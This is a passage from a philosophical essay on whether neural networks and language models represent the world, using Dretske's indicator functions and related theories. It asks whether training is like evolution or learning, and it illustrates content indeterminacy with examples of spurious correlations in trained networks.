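However, deployment functions change whenever people change their plans. Suppose an airport buys a network that learned to spot birds and uses it only to spot drones, which trigger it nearly as well. The state that responded to birds now has the function of indicating drones, and responding to a bird is now an error, although nothing inside the network has changed. This may be a sensible way for the airport's engineers to describe the system, but as an account of what the network itself represents, it breaks Dretske's rule about recipes, because the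 airport's intentions are one of the ingredients. Deployment functions also don't show that training gives no functions, since a guide dog's eyes serve its owner's purposes and also have a function that they would have had without an owner.

On Butlin's account, training preserves some features of a network because of their effects, and the function of such a feature is to have the effect that caused it to persist, whatever anyone intended. He admits that this needs some restriction. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. He therefore follows Nicholas Shea in holding that only certain processes produce functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Both can build up complex features and allow a system to achieve the same result under varying conditions. Theories that base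 content on function require a process of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein likewise hold that training meets this requirement. *Learning and Selection* argues that many kinds of learning do not involve selection, so their claim depends on what kind of process training is.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid the dispute about functions. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe their argument, language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. If so, the origin of a model's internal states doesn't matter. But the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the model's answers have meaning only for the people who read them.

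The comparison with teaching gives a better answer to the objection. A teacher decides that a child will learn the word "bird" before "finch", and tells her when she is right. The teacher's intentions explain why the child acquired this concept and not another, but nobody thinks the concept therefore belongs to the teacher. The training rule supports the same conclusion, because the label enters the calculation only as a 1 or 0. If a mindless process had supplied the same numbers for the same pictures, the weights would have changed in the same way. People's understanding of the labels explains why the numbers correlate with birds, but the theory requires only the correlation.

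These replies leave one difference between the rat and AlexNet. The rat wanted food, and food was good for it, whereas AlexNet wants nothing and doesn't benefit from lower error in any obvious way. If a state has a function of its own only when it serves the interests of the system it belongs to, AlexNet's states have none. Dretske's definition of an indicator function doesn't require a state to serve such interests. His account of recruitment does refer to the rat's desire for food, but he took that desire to be only a tendency to learn whatever brings food. On that analysis, a network's tendency to keep whatever reduces error looks rather similar.

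### Words or the world?

A classifier's states have some connection with birds through photographs. A language model that has received only text seems to have a weaker connection with them. Training may give its states functions, but perhaps these are functions of indicating facts about words, such as that "bird" is likely to come next, and a state with that function would not be the concept BIRD.

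In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the worry with an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages in English through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never had any contact with coconuts, so it is hard to see how its signal for "coconut" could be about them. Bender and Koller argue that language models are in the same position as the octopus.

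Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about models that only predict text. It argues that because these models perform only linguistic tasks, they cannot understand human languages. On this view, the task matters more than the kind of input, since a system that receives only text might still have a task whose success depends on something other than text.

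In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models have such tasks. They divide the problem into two requirements, which correspond to the two parts of an indicator function. A model's states must carry information about things in the world, and they must have the function of carrying it.

They think the first requirement is easy to meet. The people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world, and what they wrote depends on what they found there. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because of what others have said or written. A language model is connected to the world in the same way, through what people have written.

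Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a serious difficulty in the fact that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, which makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is less of a problem if the model's state has to indicate a general fact, such as that coconuts grow on palms, rather than the presence of a coconut, because true statements of general facts are common in text and do not depend on where the writer is.

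Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions to show that the states have the right function. The proximate function of a language model is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions are whatever else training selects it to achieve by predicting tokens, much as a heart pumps blood by contracting. These ultimate functions can depend on the world.

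Their more cautious argument concerns prediction alone. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation behind a text can predict the text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Training will therefore tend to favour models that track situations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. It developed internal states that track whether each square is empty or holds the current player's piece or the opponent's. When researchers altered these states, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

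The Othello example is less helpful than it looks, because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whether or not anyone played the game. A state that tracks the position will therefore always agree with the text. Most text doesn't determine the facts it describes in this way. Suppose that most of the documents about Australia's capital in a model's training data wrongly call it Sydney. Training on prediction will push the model towards "Sydney". The training corrects failures to match the documents, which suggests that the resulting state has the function of indicating what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction gives states functions concerning the world in limited domains, of which games are the clearest case.

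They make a stronger claim about training on human feedback. In the usual method, the model gives several answers to each question, and people rank the answers by standards that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and engineers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, they will rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", however many documents contain the mistake that Sydney is the capital. The feedback therefore depends on a fact about Australia, and any internal state that helps the model give the true answer survives training because it helps in this way.

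This stage of training also resembles the training of Dretske's rat more closely than the earlier stage does. Learning to predict text may already have given the model a state that distinguishes the true answer from the common one, just as the rat could see the light before it learned to press the lever. Feedback then gives that state control over the model's answers.

One objection is that people reward what they believe, which is not always true. If they also think that Australia's capital is Sydney, their feedback will reinforce the mistake. But teachers make mistakes too, and children still learn what birds are if the teachers' corrections depend on birds often enough. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, it also does not matter that models trained in this way still give false answers, because a state can misrepresent the world only if it has the function of representing it.

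Their argument implies that SayCan, a system that connects a language model to a robot, gives the model no new content, because its developers did not train the model on whether the robot's actions succeeded. RT-2, which was trained to control a robot, may have gained some. On this view, having a body or receiving images makes no difference to a model's content unless training selects states for how well they help the model deal with the world.

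It also follows that two identical networks could differ in what they represent. An untrained network could, by coincidence, have exactly the same weights as a trained one. It would produce the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would represent nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its answers correct and others mistaken. A little training would begin to change this.

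Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, would presumably disagree. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how internal states relate to one another. On this view, we can find out what a model's states mean only by examining the relations between them, not from its training data or objective. These relations would be the same in the accidental copy. But relations among a model's own states do not seem enough to connect any of them with birds. The octopus's signal for "coconut" might be related in all the right ways to its signals for "palm" and "milk" without being about coconuts.

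Williams considers a theory that adds a connection with the world. On this theory, a set of internal states represents a set of things partly because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that become active when the rat is in particular locations. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles a map. In some models of route planning, rats use this map to find the shortest way to a goal.

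Researchers have found similar matches in language models. In a 2021 study, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave several models colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the patterns of activity these produced with a standard chart of how similar the colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns. The match was modest but better than chance. Other researchers have found that activity in language models varies along certain dimensions with the dates of events and the locations of landmarks.

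Williams warns that such a match does not show that the model represents colours. Such matches are extremely common, and some are coincidences. A model's states might also match the colours only because they match something else that resembles them, such as how people use colour words. The match gives the states content only if the system uses it and the system's success at some task depends on how good the match is. The rat reaches its goal because its map resembles the place it is in. If a text-only model's tasks involve nothing but text, a match with the world beyond the text may never explain its success.

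Williams nevertheless considers it a live possibility that such models represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment that suggests how to test this. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, a language model from 2020, how a few colour words correspond to the numerical codes that computers use to display colours, then asked it for the codes of other colours, and it did well. If its success depended on an internal arrangement of colours, distorting that arrangement should make its answers worse in predictable ways. But people also write down colour codes, so the model could have learned which codes usually appear beside which words. The test would have to show that it was relying on how the colours are related instead.

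## Is training more like evolution or like an individual's learning?

If training gives a network's states functions, the kind of process it is still matters, because Dretske classified states by where their functions come from. A state that gets its function from learning is a candidate for a concept, while one that gets it from evolution is at best a candidate for nonconceptual representation, like a newborn's visual states. Training is hard to classify. It changes the network itself, as learning does. But a chatbot's main training is over before a user opens a conversation, and every copy starts in the same state. From the user's point of view, the results of training look more like what an animal inherits.

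### The case for each comparison

Evolution requires a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring. Ordinary training instead repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network in response to its errors. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) therefore groups gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, with the changes in connections between brain cells that let animals learn. In that paper, evolution sets the state from which a network starts learning.

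*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares a language model's weights to the connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Both slowly accumulate general knowledge, the weights during training on text. The brain also stores memories of particular events in the hippocampus and replays them during sleep, which gradually trains the cortex. The paper likens this to fine-tuning, further training after the main run that can move information from a model's conversations into its weights.

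On the other side, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls training conceptually analogous to evolutionary selection, because the "fittest" weights remain at the end. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe training as artificial selection. They note that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction that reduces error, but they argue that this difference doesn't affect whether the resulting states have functions. They may be right, but the difference does make training look more like learning. Selection and learning can also overlap. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* discusses a theory on which the brain works by variation and selection, first among connections and then among groups of neurons.

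The amount of training data also suggests that training is more like evolution. Models learn from trillions of words, far more than any person ever hears, and they start from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), and infers that training on text and training by reward both lie between human evolution and human learning.

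The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy accepts training on text as a crude counterpart of evolution, but stresses that it works differently. In remarks quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate people and what people have put on the internet. According to the blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel contrasted what the two processes pass on. Evolution has to fit everything into about three gigabytes of DNA, so it gives animals a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. A trained model, however, starts every conversation with information such as the capital of Poland.

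Most of these differences don't matter to Dretske's argument. He denied that the moth dives because of what its internal state means, since the moth's genes gave that state control over diving. The question is therefore whether a state came to control an individual's behaviour because of what it indicated to that individual. A child who needed a million examples to learn what birds are would still have learned it, so the amount of data is irrelevant. By this standard, training is learning, provided that the individual is the network being trained.

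It also doesn't matter much that training ends before people use the network. Someone who lost the ability to form lasting memories at 40 would keep the concepts she had learned as a child. As Goldstein and Levinstein read Dretske's early theory, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so he expected the period to end. A network with fixed weights resembles the device that signals gear changes, which Dretske thought had no concepts because it couldn't adjust its ranges. But the device never learned its ranges, and a language model can still adapt to what it reads.

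### From training text to the prompt

A language model is trained in several stages, which don't all give its states the same functions. Training on text favours whatever people are likely to write, whereas human feedback can favour what is true. Williams therefore concludes that training on text gives a model as a whole only the function of predicting text, while human feedback can also give it the function of answering truthfully.

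Even a model trained only on text might represent the world in order to predict that text. For instance, to imitate someone who knows little geography, it might start from a country's real capital and then give a different answer. But it might also rely directly on which words tend to go together.

Developers also reward models for solving problems in mathematics and programming, where the reward can depend on whether the solution is correct rather than on a human judge's opinion. Whether a computer program runs correctly, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. An internal state that indicates a bug could therefore gain control of what the model writes because it indicates bugs, whether or not a judge knows about them. The model is then in much the same position as the rat with the lever, because the results of its actions determine what it does next time.

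A trained model can also pick up a new task from its prompt, the text it receives from a user. If the prompt is "sparrow: dax, trout: wug, eagle: dax, salmon:", a capable model will answer "wug". The examples change the model's activations but not its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it genuine learning, citing work from 2022 that found it functionally equivalent to gradient descent. They argue that examples in a prompt can give a model's states functions that concern the world if they set a standard that depends on the world, as the colour codes given to GPT-3 did. The states lose these functions when the prompt is gone.

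In one respect this fits Dretske's sketch better than training does. The model already had states that distinguished birds from fish, just as the rat could already see the light, and the prompt changes only what those states cause. But the rat got food when it pressed the lever, whereas the model has only read some correct answers. Shea (2018) argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that when people pick up a behaviour just by seeing others perform it, feedback has not stabilised that behaviour, so any function it has must come from somewhere else.

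The state's function might come from the mechanism that does the learning. An infant can learn to recognise a new person's face without any reward. On Shea's account, her new ability has the function of tracking that person because evolution gave infants a mechanism for learning faces. Similarly, training may have given the model a mechanism for picking up patterns in prompts, and the state that now produces "wug" may get its function from that mechanism. In that case, training is like evolution, and what the model does with the prompt is like the infant's learning.

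In some conversations, a model does get feedback. It may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so that the results of its own actions change what it does. This is closer to recruitment, but the change is lost when the conversation ends unless developers train the model on a record of it. Amodei places in-context learning between people's short-term and long-term learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats training on text as a case of in-context learning, with the entire training data as the context. On this view, training is the slowest of several levels of learning, and there may be no sharp line between something like evolution and something like learning.

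### Copies and Swampman

People usually use copies of the network that developers trained, and it isn't obvious that a copy has learned anything. In 1987 Donald Davidson described an extreme kind of copy. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This Swampman walks and talks like the man, but he has no ancestors and no past. If content depends on a history of selection or learning, as Dretske and others hold, Swampman has no thoughts when he first appears.

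Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses a heart attack to explain the reasoning. A man clutches his chest, and a swamp duplicate appears, clutching its own. The man's heart is failing to perform its function, but nothing is wrong with the duplicate's heart, because nothing ever gave it a function. Likewise, if the duplicate's visual system has no function, it can't represent the world incorrectly, and therefore can't represent it correctly either.

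Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that Swampman can't begin to learn, since learning depends on basic capacities that get their functions from evolution. At best he can "replica-learn". This would be a problem for the claim that networks learn, since they start from random weights and have no evolved capacities to build on. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that any theory that bases content solely on evolutionary history will have trouble with language models.

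A network that got its weights by coincidence would be like Swampman, but the copies that companies make get their weights from a trained original. Lalor argues that a structure has content only if there is a causal reason for its continued presence, and that this reason must be of a kind that gives the structure a function. Evolution and learning can supply such a reason, and he thinks other processes could too. An ordinary copy of a network seems to meet this condition. Its bird-detecting unit influences the answer "bird" because the corresponding unit in the original indicated birds during training. The copy's unit therefore inherits its function, much as a newborn's heart has a function because of what its ancestors' hearts did.

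This creates a problem for Dretske, because he treated inherited functions as the mark of experience rather than thought. If every copy is a separate individual, only the original network learned anything, and the copies inherited their functions, as moths do. The original could then have the concept BIRD while a perfect copy lacked it, even though no test of their present behaviour or workings could tell them apart. This is hard to believe, especially since it may be unclear which network is the original. Developers train a large model across many chips and repeatedly save its weights.

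It seems better to say that a copied network is still the same network, just as a reprinted novel is still the same novel, and that all its copies share one history of learning. But only the copy that takes part in a conversation picks up anything from it, so in that case it is natural to count the copies separately. Whether training is learning therefore depends partly on how we count networks, which seems too minor a matter to decide whether something has concepts.

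### A broader account of function

Shea's theory makes content depend less on these choices. On his account, an outcome is a function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning across a range of circumstances, and natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised it. (Shea also allows for functions that come from deliberate design, but he doesn't use them to explain where meaning originally comes from.)

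One of his examples is a device that moves along a line. It subtracts its position, r, from a stored number, t, and the result sets its speed and direction:

t − r

Suppose t is 10. At position 4 the result is 6, so the device moves forward. At position 12 the result is −2, so it moves back, and at 10 it stops. Now suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembled the device by chance. If another tremor changes t to 15, the device will stop at 15 instead, and we would have no grounds for calling this a mistake.

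But suppose there is a power source at position 10, and t kept changing at random until the device happened to recharge there, which fixed t at 10. The device now goes to 10 because of what happened when it went there before. If a tremor changes t to 15, stopping at 15 is a failure. On Shea's account, Swampman similarly represents nothing at first but soon begins to, as he acts and gets feedback. Lalor thinks this could happen within a single act, so that Swampman's states are about a fly by the time he is following it with his eyes and waving it away.

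Landau and Keren use Shea's theory to argue that language models can represent things despite having no evolutionary history, because learning can also stabilise successful behaviour. This argument gives less support to the claim that an accidental duplicate of a network with fixed weights represents anything. Unlike Swampman, who goes on learning, the duplicate could acquire only the short-lived functions that come from a prompt.

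The theory is also relevant to the worry that a network gains nothing from lower error. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain. Learning gives this behaviour a new function, even though it doesn't help the rat survive or breed. So a learned function need not serve the learner's interests.

However, Shea's theory makes it easier to argue that a network represents birds, but not that it has the concept BIRD. In his theory, selection and learning both give states content, and he doesn't claim that only one of them produces concepts. He sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness to explain simpler states, such as those that guide a reaching arm. An account of concepts based on his theory would have to add something about how a thinker uses them.

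### Judgement without sensation

If training is learning, nearly all of a network's functions are acquired. On Dretske's theory, a network could then judge that there is a bird in a photograph without visual experience of it. The brightness values it receives contain the kind of detail an experience would, but they don't count as one because evolution did not give them the function of indicating anything.

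Suppose instead that training is like evolution and that only adaptation to a prompt is like learning. The states that training produces then have something like systemic functions, and the model can learn to use them to sort things during a conversation. Dretske required an experience to have a systemic function and to be open to calibration by learning, and these states appear to meet both conditions. On this classification, the model may have experiences but only fleeting concepts. The same model may have judgements without experiences if we treat training as an individual's learning.

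Dretske could avoid this result by claiming that only natural selection produces systemic functions. But he would then need to explain what natural selection contributes to experience that training could not. Unless he can, the example is a reason to doubt that the origin of a state's function determines whether the state is an experience.

Many theories of consciousness give no role to origins. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers global workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once. Stanislas Dehaene, its best-known advocate, and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious if its owner represents herself as being in it. Integrated information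 theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a causal whole, and implies that some existing AI systems are slightly conscious. A network could meet any of these conditions whether its functions were learned or inherited, or it had none, and Swampman would meet them as soon as he appeared.

Other researchers, including Anil Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith, regard conscious AI as a distant prospect if it is possible at all. Some sceptics suspect that experience requires biological processes that computer chips can't reproduce. If so, networks have no experiences, however their states got their functions. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 60 per cent expected it by 2100. He concludes that nobody knows who is right, and that people will probably build many AI systems whose consciousness is disputed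 before anybody finds out.

Very little about a network's moral status follows from its judging that there is a bird, because making that judgement does not mean that anything can go well or badly for it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention one way to argue for moral status, which is to hold that frustrating a being's desires harms it, but they add that consciousness may also be necessary. This argument needs to show that the network has desires as well as judgements, and that frustrating those desires matters even if the network feels nothing.

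For Dretske, a desire is a tendency to learn whatever brings a certain result, so the first of these is easy to show. But it is hard to see why frustrating a desire in that thin sense would harm a network that feels nothing. A network that did have experiences might matter morally even if it had no concepts, as a newborn baby does.

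## Does a learned function settle what a state is about?

Even if training counts as learning and gives a unit in a network the function of indicating something, it may still be unclear what the unit is supposed to indicate. If every bird in the training pictures was photographed in flight, each picture of a bird was also a picture of the sky, and the unit could have acquired the function of indicating either.

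Dretske needs functions to settle what a state is about because indication alone cannot. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody has pushed the button. The ringing then indicates only that current is flowing in the circuit, which is true. People call it a false alarm because they know what doorbells are for. In a brain or a network, learning has to pick out one of the many things that a state indicates, as people's purposes do for the doorbell.

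### Butterflies and switches

Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the plants they eat, and a bird that has tasted one soon learns to leave them alone. Viceroys look like monarchs, and biologists long thought that they were harmless. Stich asks what a bird represents once it has learned to avoid butterflies that look like this, given that it cannot tell the two species apart. Where there are no viceroys, some state of its brain occurs only when a monarch is nearby, so the state indicates monarchs. Where viceroys are common, the same state indicates only that there is a monarch or a viceroy. (David Ritland and Lincoln Brower showed in 1991 that viceroys taste bad to birds too, but the same problem arises with any mimic that really is harmless.)

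Stich then imagines that the birds live across a region with many viceroys at one end, none at the other and steadily fewer in between. Somewhere between the two ends, the state stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating "monarch", but there is no principled place to draw the line. When a bird in the middle avoids a very rare viceroy, the bird may be wrongly representing the viceroy as "monarch" or correctly representing it as "monarch or viceroy".

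A blurred boundary is not a disaster in itself, since few words have sharp ones. But it also seems to follow that two birds with identical brains that have eaten the same butterflies could represent different things because of viceroys that neither has ever met. Dretske apparently accepted results of this kind. Fodor (1984) says in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that Dretske discussed a planet that has both water and XYZ, an imaginary substance that people cannot tell from water. On Dretske's view, someone there who learns the concept from samples of only one of them has the concept of something that is either water or XYZ.

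The rat with the lever raises a different difficulty, because the things its state indicates all occur together. In Stich's description, the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and closes switch B, and switch B connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that pressing the lever will now bring food, and even that the city's power grid is working. Stich is willing to rule out the power grid, but he cannot see why C should have the function of indicating the light rather than the available food.

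He thinks the same problem arises outside laboratories. A dog called Fido has a master who, when drunk, fumbles with the door lock and beats him. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. His internal state might represent the sound, his master's drunkenness, or the fact that he will be beaten unless he hides.

Suppose the wire to the food dispenser comes loose, so that the light goes on and the rat presses the lever but gets no food. C is then correct if it means that the light is on, but wrong if it means that pressing will bring food. Under Dretske's definition, C represents the condition that it indicated and that led to its recruitment. But C gained control of the lever because it occurred with the light and the light occurred with food, and an explanation of the rat's learning has to mention both.

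Dretske argued that a child who learns "water" has not acquired the concept of something containing oxygen, since she doesn't apply the word to rust. His argument suggests a way to decide whether the rat's state is about the light or the food. We could disconnect the food and see whether the rat still presses when the light comes on. It will, at least for a while, so it seems to be responding to the light.

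But the same test raises a problem in the case of the child who calls an aeroplane "bird". She responds to both aeroplanes and birds, so by this test her concept covers both, and she has applied it correctly. Dretske counted this as a false belief. If her responses to new samples show that her concept is not about oxygen, he needs to explain why her response to the aeroplane doesn't show that her concept covers more than birds.

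### When does the lesson end?

In 1981 Dretske argued that a child's state can mean "bird" even if an aeroplane later produces it, because what happens during the learning period fixes what the state means. The teacher makes sure that only birds produce the state during that period, so anything else that produces it afterwards causes a mistake.

Fodor called this move "ingenious but hopeless". People go on refining their concepts, so there is no principled moment at which the lesson ends and mistakes become possible. The move also works only for learned states, and so does not explain how innate information could be false. His main objection, however, allows Dretske a sharply defined lesson in which the child never errs:

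1. During the lesson, birds and nothing else produce a certain state in the child.
2. After the lesson, an aeroplane produces it.
3. An aeroplane would also have produced it during the lesson, if the child had seen one.
4. What the state means depends on what would have produced it during the lesson, and not only on what did.
5. So the lesson connected the state with birds or aeroplanes.
6. So the state means "bird or aeroplane", and the child has made no mistake.

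The fourth step is the questionable one, but Dretske's treatment of water and XYZ seems to commit him to it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that the problem still has no generally agreed solution.

Fodor considers a reply on Dretske's behalf. The teacher would have corrected the child for calling an aeroplane "bird" during the lesson, but not for calling a bird "bird", and perhaps this difference makes the state mean "bird". Fodor objects that the state's meaning would then depend on what the teacher intends to reward. Intentions already have content, so a theory meant to explain content can't rely on them.

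The objection has less force where no teacher is involved. A bird that eats a harmless mimic of the monarch finds that it tastes fine, whatever anyone intends. But the objection has great force against a network that learns from labelled pictures. If the training set contains no aeroplanes, its labels don't determine how an aeroplane would have been labelled. To say that the label would have been "not a bird", we seem to need to appeal to the thoughts of the people who labelled the pictures.

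Dretske tried another answer in 1986. Suppose an animal recognises a poison by its smell and can learn to recognise it by new signs, such as a colour or a place. Its internal state cannot represent a fixed list of signs, because the list changes as the animal learns. The poison is the one thing the state has indicated throughout. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning and an unchanging meaning fails to show that misrepresentation is possible. One reason to doubt Dretske's answer is that the state might still mean "any of the signs that this animal could ever learn".

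Fodor's own 1987 theory does not depend on learning. Foxes sometimes make Joan think "cat", but they wouldn't if cats didn't, whereas cats still would if foxes didn't. On Fodor's theory, this is why her state means "cat". That is the right answer for Joan, but it is less clear what makes the fox connection depend on the cat connection. *Covariance II* remarks that philosophers who base content on what reliably goes with a state have only a few basic tools.

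### Looking at where the errors lead

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske was wrong to base a state's content on what it indicated during past learning. If indication has to be perfect during learning, a state can misrepresent only after the learner leaves the conditions in which it learned. But real learners constantly make mistakes while learning, and experts go on improving for decades. If indication can be imperfect, as Dretske later allowed, too many things qualify as the state's content. A state that helps a bird catch its food might indicate houseflies, flies, prey, or small dark moving specks, each to some degree, and reward is sensitive only to how well each correlates with success.

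Buckner therefore bases content on what further learning would do. On his theory, a state represents the property it would probably come to indicate better if error correction in the learner's environment changed it. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at a zoo, she said "Look at the big kitty!" She could not yet tell cats from tigers, but further experience would very probably teach her the difference. Her concept was therefore already about cats, and she was mistaken in applying it to the tiger.

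This kind of learning does not need a teacher who knows the right answer. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers. When it doesn't, she has evidence that something was wrong, and she may give more weight to quacking in future. She learns by checking her predictions against what she sees and hears next, so nobody has to know in advance that her concept is coming to be about ducks. But a frog that snaps at air-gun pellets as if they were flies will never learn to stop. Buckner denies that the frog has this kind of content, though it may have a simpler kind.

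The theory also suggests experiments. Researchers disagreed about whether ravens represent that a rival can see them or only where the rival's eyes are pointing. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner trained ravens to watch through a peephole while a person hid food, which the ravens could then steal. Later the ravens hid food themselves in a room with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from next door. They guarded the food as they did when a rival was watching, although no eyes were visible and they had never hidden food near an open peephole. Buckner concludes that they had been representing seeing all along, though some sceptics are unconvinced.

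Some indeterminacy remains, because a child's concept might be about as likely to develop into TIGER as into CAT, or might split into both. Buckner welcomes such cases as questions for research. A more troubling consequence is that what a child thinks now depends on what she would learn later. Someone who lost the ability to learn would seem to lose some of the content of her thoughts, unless we count what she would have learned with a healthy memory.

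Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labels, because whoever supplies the labels does what a theory of content is supposed to explain. He prefers networks that learn by predicting their own input. A language model learns this way during its main training, so it might meet the theory's requirements then. But once its developers fix the weights, it can't make lasting corrections, like the frog.

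### Is an indicator a representation at all?

All of these theories assume that the state represents something. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, doubts that states like the rat's do. He holds that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it serves as one. He calls this the job description challenge. If a biologist calls a structure a pump but, when asked how it works, says only that it absorbs a chemical, she has described a sponge. Similarly, Ramsey thinks that Dretske has described a causal relay, a state that something reliably triggers and that then triggers something else.

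Ramsey separates the challenge of explaining how a state serves as a representation from the question of where its content comes from. A compass needle can indicate north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation because someone reads it to find her way. Nobody reads the states inside a rat or a network. Ramsey believes that older theories, which treat thinking as computation with symbols, can still explain how inner states serve as representations, but that theories based on neural networks mostly cannot.

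*Representation Re-construed* lists some consequences that Ramsey draws from treating such relays as representations. A gun's firing pin would represent whether someone has pulled the trigger, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen. The paper agrees that this is absurd but questions whether Ramsey has fairly described how scientists use the word "representation".

Dretske can exclude the rust, since nothing gave it the job of indicating anything. The firing pin is harder to exclude, because gunmakers put it there to respond to the trigger. He might say that its job is to fire the gun rather than to indicate that someone has pulled the trigger. But then Ramsey can say that C's job is to make the rat press the lever when the light is on, and that this doesn't require C to represent the light.

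Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, extends the challenge to states that direct what a system does, such as motor commands, and argues that existing answers do not cover them. This is relevant to C because Dretske thought it both represented the light and guided the rat's behaviour. Buckner's theory at least gives misrepresentation a role, since an animal that detects an error changes the state that led to it, which a firing pin does not do.

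### A bird, the sky and an aeroplane

The same problem can arise in the small network that sorts photographs into birds and non-birds. Suppose the network has two useful units, B and S. B responds to the shape of a bird, and S responds to open sky. In the training set, every bird is flying against open sky, and no other picture shows any sky. Both units therefore have an activation of 1 for every bird picture and 0 for every other picture.

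The training rule changes each weight according to the network's error and the unit's activation. These are the same for B and S, so if their weights start out equal, they stay equal. Suppose that training leaves both weights at 4, and that the network subtracts 4 from the total before turning it into a probability, ŷ, that the picture shows a bird:

z = 4B + 4S − 4

ŷ = 1/(1 + e^−z)

We can then test what the network has learned by giving it kinds of pictures that were not included in its training. A picture of an aeroplane activates B halfway because an aeroplane looks somewhat like a bird.

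| Picture | B | S | z | ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in the sky | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Dog on grass | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Bird on grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Empty sky | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Aeroplane in the sky | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The network classifies the aeroplane as a bird with high confidence, and it gives no clear classification for a real bird on grass. Nothing in its training led it to weight one unit more heavily than the other, because both predicted the labels perfectly.

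### What networks pick up on

Something similar happens in real networks. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the water birds had water behind them and 95 per cent of the land birds had land behind them. A network trained to tell the two groups apart was right about 97 per cent of the time overall, but only about 60 per cent of the time when a water bird appeared on land.

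Such a network may still have learned a good deal about the birds. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which background and bird were not correlated. Accuracy on the hardest group rose above 90 per cent. The network already had states that distinguished the birds, but its original training had made its answers depend too much on the background.

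Programs that learn from reward can make similar mistakes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained one on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. During training, the program would have received the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. The figure for a standard network was 22 per cent, although it classified ordinary photographs well. Retraining it on pictures with scrambled textures raised the figure to 81 per cent. In 2023 a much larger Google model reached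 87 per cent.

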